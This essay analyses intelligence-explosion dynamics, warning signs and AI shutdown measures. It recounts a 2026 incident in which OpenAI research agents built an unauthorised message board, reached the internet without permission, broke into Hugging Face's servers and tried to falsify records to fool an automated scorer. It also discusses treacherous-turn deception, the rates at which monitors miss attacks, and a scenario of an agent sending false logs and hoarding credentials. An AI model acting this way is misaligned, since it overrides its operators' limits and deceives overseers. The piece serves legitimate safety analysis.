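The length of each research cycle, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the generation time, limits how fast growth can accelerate. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot head towards infinity on a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the example with *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes less than a month after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can currently take three months or more, so a laboratory that had to train a new model for every doubling could not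 keep up that pace.

Developers can get round this by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the training itself. But if each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time, however short, growth can't become infinite in a finite time. Growth could still be fast, since software that doubled once a month would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord also identifies a neglected middle class of outcomes, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

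### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in AI algorithms that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate even without more chips. The evidence is mixed. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI put *r* at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually detailed development records. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

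The simple model gives nearly the same answer. If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, the pace increases tenfold in about 17 months.

These estimates are fragile because nobody observes *r* directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that when research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Both rates are uncertain. In the studies they collect, efficiency improves each year by a factor of roughly 3 for a model's initial training and up to 10 for all software methods together. Staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the supply of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3.

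If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and made up a third of research effort, with computing power making up the rest, then *r* is about 1.0 if efficiency triples each year and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Another study in the same collection found that efficiency at the largest scale improved only 2.5-fold a year, which would put *r* at about 0.8. The available data therefore fit both a loop that slows down and one that speeds up sharply.

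Leaving out computing power makes the returns look better than they are. Counting only staff as effort raises the figures from 1.0 and 2.1 to 1.2 and 2.5. Past researchers had many more chips each year, so an estimate that credits all their progress to labour will exaggerate what more labour alone could achieve.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. The claim that growth will be very fast for a long period is extraordinary, he says, and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He did not find it in the arguments of Bostrom or the philosopher David Chalmers.

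One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites research on computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

That example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Over those 43 years, effort grew 18-fold while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase. By the formula above, *r* for chips was about five. Ideas got much harder to find, but the results grew far faster than the effort. The simple model also allows for growing difficulty, since even at *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last. Thorstad is right that difficulty increases, but an explosion requires only that it increase slowly enough.

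His stronger objection is that more computing power may bring much smaller gains in intelligence. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in rating. If intelligence works the same way, a laboratory could make its software a million times more efficient and get only a modestly better researcher.

The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the choice of units. A gain of 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Nobody knows whether the ability to do research behaves more like the rating or the odds. Thorstad's objection does show why *r* alone cannot settle the question. *r* measures improvement in software, and an explosion also needs better software to produce correspondingly more research.

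Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth. A limit on energy or chips would eventually end any explosion, but if AI had already become far better than people at research by then, people might have lost the chance to control it.

### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

Yudkowsky had tried to state the problem more exactly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called the key quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms, which then lets it think more or better. He wanted to know whether each round of improvement would produce large enough gains to make the next round bigger.

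He gave a much simpler version of the idea in a 1996 essay. If people double computer speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, and the next takes six months. All the doublings would be complete within four years. This halving depends on the assumption that each doubling takes no more research than the last, which in the simple model means that *r* is infinitely large. Bloom's figures for chips contradict that assumption.

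By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the returns as an open question, although he still expected them to be high. His main evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved over millions of years under natural selection, a fairly steady process that did not itself improve. If each improvement had required exponentially more searching than the last, he reasoned, progress should have slowed drastically. An AI would also be able to use its improvements to search better.

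This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level. It is weak evidence about returns beyond that level, and the way evolution changes brains is a poor guide to how hard it is to improve a language model. Yudkowsky did not offer a figure comparable to *r*. He proposed that each side write down its growth curves and say which ones the historical record ruled out. Economists have since begun to do this, and so far the record has not ruled out either side's curves.

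### The computing bottleneck

An AI research workforce can grow quickly by copying itself, but its supply of chips can't grow as quickly. Researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run the AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments and other preparatory work.

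If computing power supplies two thirds of research effort and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises total effort by only 2^(1/3) − 1, or 26%, because the added researchers must share the same chips. The loop would then accelerate only if *r* were above three, well above the estimates for AI research.

The usual reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. An improvement that halves the computing a training run needs lets researchers do twice as many runs of the same size. Effective computing power then grows along with the workforce, and the critical value of *r* returns to one.

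The reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as their best models grow. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both possibilities in 2025 with data from leading laboratories. When they measured total research computing, labour and computing appeared to be good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. When they instead counted how many experiments at the scale of the best models the computing could support, the elasticity was about zero, so extra labour could hardly replace missing computing. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is not possible in the second case. They also point out that researchers can already use very small experiments to predict some large-scale results, and might learn to do so more reliably.

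Choosing better experiments would also help. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes judge better than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking.

This weakens the bottleneck argument, because it was reasonable to expect that human judgement about what to try next would remain the limiting factor. But even a skilled experimenter cannot learn the result of a large training run without doing something like one.

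### The work that people still do

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the remaining human work limits how fast research can go. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast, and if people do only a hundredth, at most 100 times as fast. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research much more than automating the first half, and progress could accelerate sharply without a jump in the models' general ability.

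*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a condition for an intelligence explosion. In its model, research capacity grows in the long run at the slower of two rates: the rate at which better software gets more out of the available computing power, and the rate at which research becomes less limited by tasks only humans can do, as the share of those tasks shrinks. An explosion follows only if the slower rate is high enough to overcome duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

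Some tasks might remain beyond AI for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing at first and AI makes that one ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved algorithm needed no computing at all, the system would be only twice as efficient as at the start. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which the paper calls a "growth spurt". At first, outside observers could find such a spurt impossible to distinguish from an explosion.

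The acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. AI might get extremely good at making AI software efficient, because a computer can check the results within minutes, but improve much more slowly at work that depends on patients, customers or laboratory animals. That would be a poor route to general AI, but it might still produce dangerous skills in programming and computer security, where results are also quick to check.

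Cunningham and colleagues assess the loop's current state by multiplying three quantities: the return to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better software on AI capability. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds one. They estimate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI ability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the actual increase has been about 9% per point. Over a ten-point gain, productivity would have to quadruple, but at 9% per point it becomes 2.4 times as high.

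Those figures put the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, though the authors call the calculation rough and think the percentage has been rising. Ramez Naam, who draws on the same model, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, though he allows that he could be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have before him. Both estimates put the loop below the critical point in September 2026, but they imply very different amounts of time before it gets there.

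### What the laboratories have measured

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Before June, people had worked more hours than the agents. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but planning remained a tiny share of the agents' work, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

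A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models.

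Anthropic's figures have risen even faster. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with no more than broad human supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

None of these figures measures *r*, because they show how much work AI is doing, not how much better the software gets as a result. An agent that runs twice as many experiments might find twice as many improvements, or the same number and more failures. OpenAI says of its own data that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the amount of code written, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the bottlenecks.

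OpenAI's spending illustrates the gap between effort and results. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000. If AI labour grows several times over in a few months and the models improve only slightly faster, the extra labour is adding little. But it may have taken time to have an effect if improvement later speeds up a great deal.

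METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring results. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

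This is the best public evidence that the loop is already having an effect, but it doesn't show that the loop has reached its critical point. A laboratory that suddenly doubled its research effort would progress about twice as fast at first, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* were 0.8, that pace would then gradually fall unless the laboratory kept adding chips or people, whereas if the loop could sustain itself, the pace would keep rising without them.

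*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which OpenAI's uneven success rates give some reason to doubt.

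Laboratories could measure *r* much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on spending on running agents. A company could also give several teams the same number of chips but different amounts of AI labour, then compare how much each team improved a model. The results would help show how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

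### How long a takeoff might last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that a takeoff at full speed would take 18 months. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the 18-month figure in a model of an international agreement to pause AI.

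The 18-month figure is the group's judgement, from a worked example. Gan chose his model's settings to reproduce the figure, so the model is not independent evidence for it. He also repeats his main results with a takeoff of 36 months. The figure is weak evidence about *r* because his version assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout, so progress would speed up even if the software loop could not sustain itself.

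His model does show that the average speed could be misleading. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from the first milestone to the second, then about three months to cover the rest. People who judged the pace by the first year would greatly overestimate how much time was left.

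## Would the warning signs be noticed?

Even an 18-month takeoff would leave time to act only if people recognised it while it was happening. Gradualists expect warning signs from faulty systems. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there might be plenty of signs without people ever agreeing on what they meant. A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after two months of smaller incidents, gives some evidence on both views.

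### Why experts miss what is coming

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky responded to people who thought it was too early to work on making general AI safe. They proposed waiting until some event showed that general AI was near, but he thought no event would settle whether it was.

One reason the warning signs might be missed is that people on the verge of a breakthrough often don't know it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the Chicago pile. By then he knew it could, but people outside the project had learned nothing to change their minds. Yudkowsky concludes that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else can infer little about when someone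 will solve a problem from how hard it seems to them.

Two famous cases, chosen in hindsight, cannot show how often experts get this wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that many people who said "fifty years" were right. He argues that a breakthrough two years away and one fifty years away can feel the same to a researcher who doesn't yet see how to do it. A reader commenting under the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on one. The player should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the last, so a forecast can be sound and still give no warning.

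If general AI depends on a single insight that could come on any day, its arrival will be hard to forecast. If it depends instead on many small improvements, researchers can measure progress toward it, as METR does with time horizons.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts had much basis. At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot would not put away the dishes without breaking them. The other said AI would not score 80% or 90% on pronoun puzzles like Etzioni's question about the trophy. The best recent result was 50% to 60%, and a few months later a new system reached about 70%.

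He took the silence to mean that the panel had no real model of progress, because a model that could rule things out for decades should easily rule some out for two years. This doesn't quite follow, since a climate scientist can predict a warmer decade without knowing which week next year will be hot. But survey answers from the same period support his suspicion. Researchers asked when machines could do every occupation gave a median date 121 years away, while those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people said 44 years. Another commenter noted that the first group had already given dates for a series of particular jobs, which may have pushed their last answer decades later.

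Signs of progress are also open to argument. When AI first does something impressive, this is most likely because the task was easier than people had thought. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about intelligence. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, more seriously because it used more general methods. But someone could still argue that Go was also easier than people had thought.

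His predictions have had mixed results so far. He expected sober experts to hold back until general AI was very near, and then to suggest that it might be 15 or perhaps 10 years off. By early 2026 some heads of laboratories were saying one to four years, so either he was wrong about how long experts would hold back or general AI is near. He also thought that AI would seem clever in conversation only once it was already general, but chatbots reached that point years ago, before AI was general. As he predicted, people have gone on arguing, and they still disagree about what the chatbots' cleverness showed.

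### The smoke-filled room

The other half of Yudkowsky's case is that people can see a sign and still fail to act on it. He relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let what looked like smoke into the room.

When students were alone, 75% responded. When they sat in groups of three, someone responded in only three of the eight groups, although the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. Only 10% of students responded when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

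If three students each had a 75% chance of responding and paid no attention to one another, at least one would respond in 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, of groups. The actual figure was 38%, which would require each student's chance of responding to fall from 75% to about 15%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is very large.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person hides their worry and mistakes the others' calm for confidence. He says a fire alarm solves this problem. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He thinks that AI will produce many warning signs, but none that lets people act together without embarrassment, as a fire alarm does.

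According to Grace (2021), Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, that people who see others looking relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. The remedy is better evidence of the danger if this explanation is right, or permission to act if embarrassment is holding people back.

### Alarms have to be built

Grace's main objection is that fire alarms don't reliably work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, the people surrounded by actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and responded readily when a person in a vest told them to go. A fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace is not sure how much their reluctance to leave explains the deaths.

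She thinks people usually escape danger through a more gradual process. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and concern grows as they compare what they find. Scientists came to worry about the ozone layer, and about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, in much the same way. A few raised the alarm early, others disagreed, and evidence and argument persuaded more of them. She thinks the fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

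One reader of *Beyond fire alarms* (the essay's title on the forum LessWrong) replied that the essay had confirmed the problem, because if most dangers come without an alarm, people have no established way to make it common knowledge that it is time to act.

Grace points out that fire alarms are things people build, which suggests a solution. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke will set off the siren and what everyone must then do. That person can be cautious without looking frightened, because they are writing the rule long before there is a fire. People also practise their response. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that school drills are largely why people leave buildings when an alarm sounds.

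Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time people would have to respond. Years of debate about the ozone layer were acceptable because the damage built up slowly. If the warning window were only a few weeks, debate would help only if people had held it beforehand and written down the result.

### When good behaviour is poor evidence

Yudkowsky and Grace both assume that there will be some warning signs. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a danger that might produce none, the "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI has goals that its makers would not accept, and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. Its best strategy while it is weak is to cooperate, but it no longer has that reason to do so once it is strong enough to resist them. Until then, its behaviour would look the same as that of an AI that shared its makers' goals.

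Bostrom thought experience could make this worse. If each more intelligent generation of AI caused fewer accidents, people would reasonably conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. They would relax their checks just as they approached the point where that stopped being true.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when the AI is better at pretending to be safe. Suppose its developers think there is a 20% chance that it is pretending, and it then passes 100 tests. If a safe system would always pass, and each test has the same independent chance of exposing a pretender, the results are as follows.

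| Chance that a pretender slips up in each test | Chance that it passes all 100 | Chance that a system with a clean record is pretending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Less than 0.001% |
| 1% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 20% |

A hundred passed tests almost rule out the possibility that an AI is pretending clumsily, but they give practically no information about whether it is pretending skillfully. More tests help only if a pretending AI would sometimes fail them.

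Garfinkel replies that people should see clumsy deception before skilful deception, which means that developers would meet the systems in the top row first. A second reply is that the AI would have to judge when it was strong enough to succeed. If it overestimated itself, it would act too early and fail, which would be a very persuasive warning shot. Both replies are weaker if ability arrives in large jumps, because one model might be in the top row and the next in the bottom row. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that current models often suspect they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

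### The Hugging Face incident

Before 2026, this debate relied heavily on analogies and small experiments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give enough dates to compare what the agents did with what people noticed.

OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It intended most of the agents running on these models to work separately, and many to have no internet access. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, and the notes grew into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

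| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message | No reported response | 60 |
| Late May | Used the board and the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity | About 46 |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and closed some weaknesses | 6 |
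| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its security tests | 4 |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new board | No reported response | 3 |
| 11 July | Began breaking into Hugging Face | | 0 |

According to OpenAI, the responders on 27 June noticed the message board and traced the alert to a security test whose agents were using it. But in early July, the leaders responding to the outage did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Rebuilding the failed service happened to erase the messages, but the agents had a replacement board running about a day after testing resumed.

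In ExploitGym, the test that led to the breach, a model must attack flawed programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat and rarely gave up.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, including Cotra, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined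 in, while a few refused. The agents that joined recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

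OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the breach began. It had detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were also attacking. Staff began stopping the tests that day and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. The company disclosed its role on 21 July.

The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the events of May or how OpenAI responded, so the public record of who missed what comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Its report includes embarrassing facts, which makes it more believable, but it may still leave out some of the company's mistakes.

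### Visible failures and wrong conclusions

As the gradualists predicted, faulty systems failed repeatedly and visibly while the agents were still far too weak to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the breach, and two weeks after the June alert. Stopping the tests at any time before 11 July, and not restarting them, would have prevented the attack. Once it began, there was much less time to respond, because the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several clusters of its computers in under 13 hours.

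Yudkowsky was right that people would misread the warning signs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists the sighting in May and the alert in June among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

But the published accounts give no sign that anyone kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. The causes appear more ordinary. The people who saw the agents' messages in May had not made their importance clear to the team that handled the outage in July. That team was dealing with a broken and compromised service, and repaired it. It probably also mattered that the June alert came from a hacking test, where staff would expect to see suspicious activity. Employees who think a strange event has an ordinary explanation may ignore it even if they aren't afraid of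 looking foolish.

Grace's view of alarms fits these events better. OpenAI's alarm went off two weeks early, but the staff who heard it looked into the cause and let the test continue. They needed a rule, agreed in advance, for what they must do after such an alarm. OpenAI has since begun writing such rules, including one under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe danger within 30 minutes.

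### Deception that nobody was reading

The incident is also relevant to the treacherous turn, because some of the agents tried to deceive the program scoring their work. They believed it would check whether they had found an answer honestly, so they looked for ways to alter the record of what they had done. Redwood Research reports that at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in doing this.

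Their attempts were clumsy, as Garfinkel would expect. The models described their plans quite openly in the reasoning they write out as they work. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were being logged, then kept discussing how to manipulate the evidence. The deception investigators saw was aimed at the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. These agents were cheating on a test rather than hiding long-term goals until they were strong enough to act on them.

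Anyone who read the reasoning could therefore have seen what was happening. OpenAI already used software to monitor such reasoning in many training runs and in most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not in these tests. The company calculates that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

That estimate is plausible, though OpenAI made it after using the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An extra day would also have helped only if somebody had used it to stop the test, and nobody had stopped it after an alert two weeks before the breach.

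The two reports differ on how far the tampering succeeded. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says agents tried to alter the record of their actions, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both could be true if they refer to different records. If agents can falsify the record of what they do, monitors will depend more on the agents' reasoning being honest, but a more capable model might reveal less in its reasoning if it expected someone to read it.

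### After the disclosure

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but people did not immediately agree on what it meant. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that others in the industry were still asking for basic facts three days after the disclosure. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement a public relations exercise first and an admission of fault second. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

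This is close to the arguable smoke that Yudkowsky described. AI agents had broken into a real company without anyone telling them to, and some observers were debating the press release. But within weeks, Sabin reports, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. State attorneys general began asking questions, and OpenAI paused some of its training. One company's admission may have made it easier for the others to come forward.

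### Why this was not a jump to general AI

The incident was a serious loss of control over particular agents, but general AI did not suddenly emerge. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part and reproduced one of the attacks. The incident involved skills in a field where AI had been improving quickly for some time.

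The agents' aims were also narrow. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The later investigation found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the answer but believed the scorer would reject it because they had got it by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. They sometimes interfered with one another, and their activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July.

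The attack on another company was an accidental by-product of training. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and had sometimes unintentionally rewarded it for getting around obstacles, but did not intend these traits to combine into an attack.

The message board in this incident did produce something like a threshold effect. It let agents keep discoveries that would otherwise have disappeared at the end of a run, and later agents could start from them. METR found that together the agents reached goals they could not have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This required only a place for agents to leave messages, with no increase in the model's intelligence. A laboratory that tested the agents one at a time would not have found out what they could do as a group.

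## Could a system be switched off in time?

Eight days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped them by ending their test runs. It could do so because the agents were still running on its own computers. People trying to stop a more dangerous system might have less time, and might not control the machines it ran on.

### How long the window lasts

Suppose the danger from an AI doubles every *d* months, and an alarm sounds when the danger reaches a fraction *f* of the level beyond which nobody can stop the system. The danger has to double log₂(1/*f*) more times to reach that level, so people have *d* × log₂(1/*f*) months after the alarm to stop the system.

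If the alarm is triggered at one eighth of the critical level, three doublings remain. In November 2026, METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, there would be 10.8 months to switch the system off. If each doubling took half as long as the last, there would be 6.3 months (3.6 + 1.8 + 0.9). If a single new model went from below the alarm level to above the critical level, there would be no time between the two.

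| Danger when the alarm sounds, as a share of the critical level | Window with steady doubling | Window if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 14.4 months | 13.5 months |
| 1/8 | 10.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 1/4 | 7.2 months | 2.7 months |
| 1/2 | 3.6 months | 0.9 months |

Waiting for one more doubling to be sure uses up a much larger share of the remaining time when progress is accelerating. A government that is warned at one eighth and acts at one quarter loses 3.6 months in either case, which is a third of its time if doubling is steady and more than half if it is accelerating.

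These numbers are only illustrations. A time horizon measures how long a task an AI can finish, not how dangerous it is. A model might learn to do longer tasks without becoming harder to stop, or suddenly become more dangerous because somebody gave it access to a bank's payment system. Nobody knows where the critical level is. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best.

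The formula is more useful in reverse, for calculating how early a warning must come. If the danger doubles every 3.6 months and a government needs a year to respond, the warning must come by the time the danger reaches a tenth of the critical level. For a laboratory that can respond within a month, the warning could come as late as about 82% of that level. A faster response can therefore compensate for a later warning, within limits.

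People have much less time to shut a system down once it has escaped and is spreading. The number of computers it controls might double every six hours, for example. If people notice when it has a thousandth of the computers it would need to be unstoppable, they have about 60 hours to act, which is plenty of time to cancel a password but probably too little to win a court case.

### From monitoring to the power grid

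*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists the available measures from the mildest to the most drastic. It puts cutting the power last because that is the least precise and most costly measure. The paper gives no times, so those below are rough estimates of how long each measure would take once somebody had decided on it.

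| Measure | Who acts | Rough speed | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the system | Minutes if monitoring is automatic, otherwise days or weeks | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | Minutes | The system has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
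| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Minutes | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours, but longer if a court has to order it | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is itself compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Probably days | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
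| 6. Cut its grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | No quick legal route in the United States | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves to computers abroad |

All the other measures depend on detection, which is still unreliable. Anthropic tested its AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026). Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the monitors may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But a system trying to avoid detection would also choose its actions carefully.

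Cancelling credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give a system access to other computers, is quick and does little damage. The software company Salesforce sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce promises that the order will work even if the agent tries to get round it. That promise probably cannot cover credentials that nobody knows the agent has, and OpenAI's agents collected several of these in July.

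A developer can shut down a model only on computers the developer controls. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the facilities that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train one. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, so there may be no developer able to shut down every copy.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which the milder measures fail one after another. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented machines in a data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false activity records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates new credentials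 in the firm's name, so nobody has a full list to cancel. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version. Everyone could find out which data centre the agent is in, but only the data centre's operator could easily turn it off.

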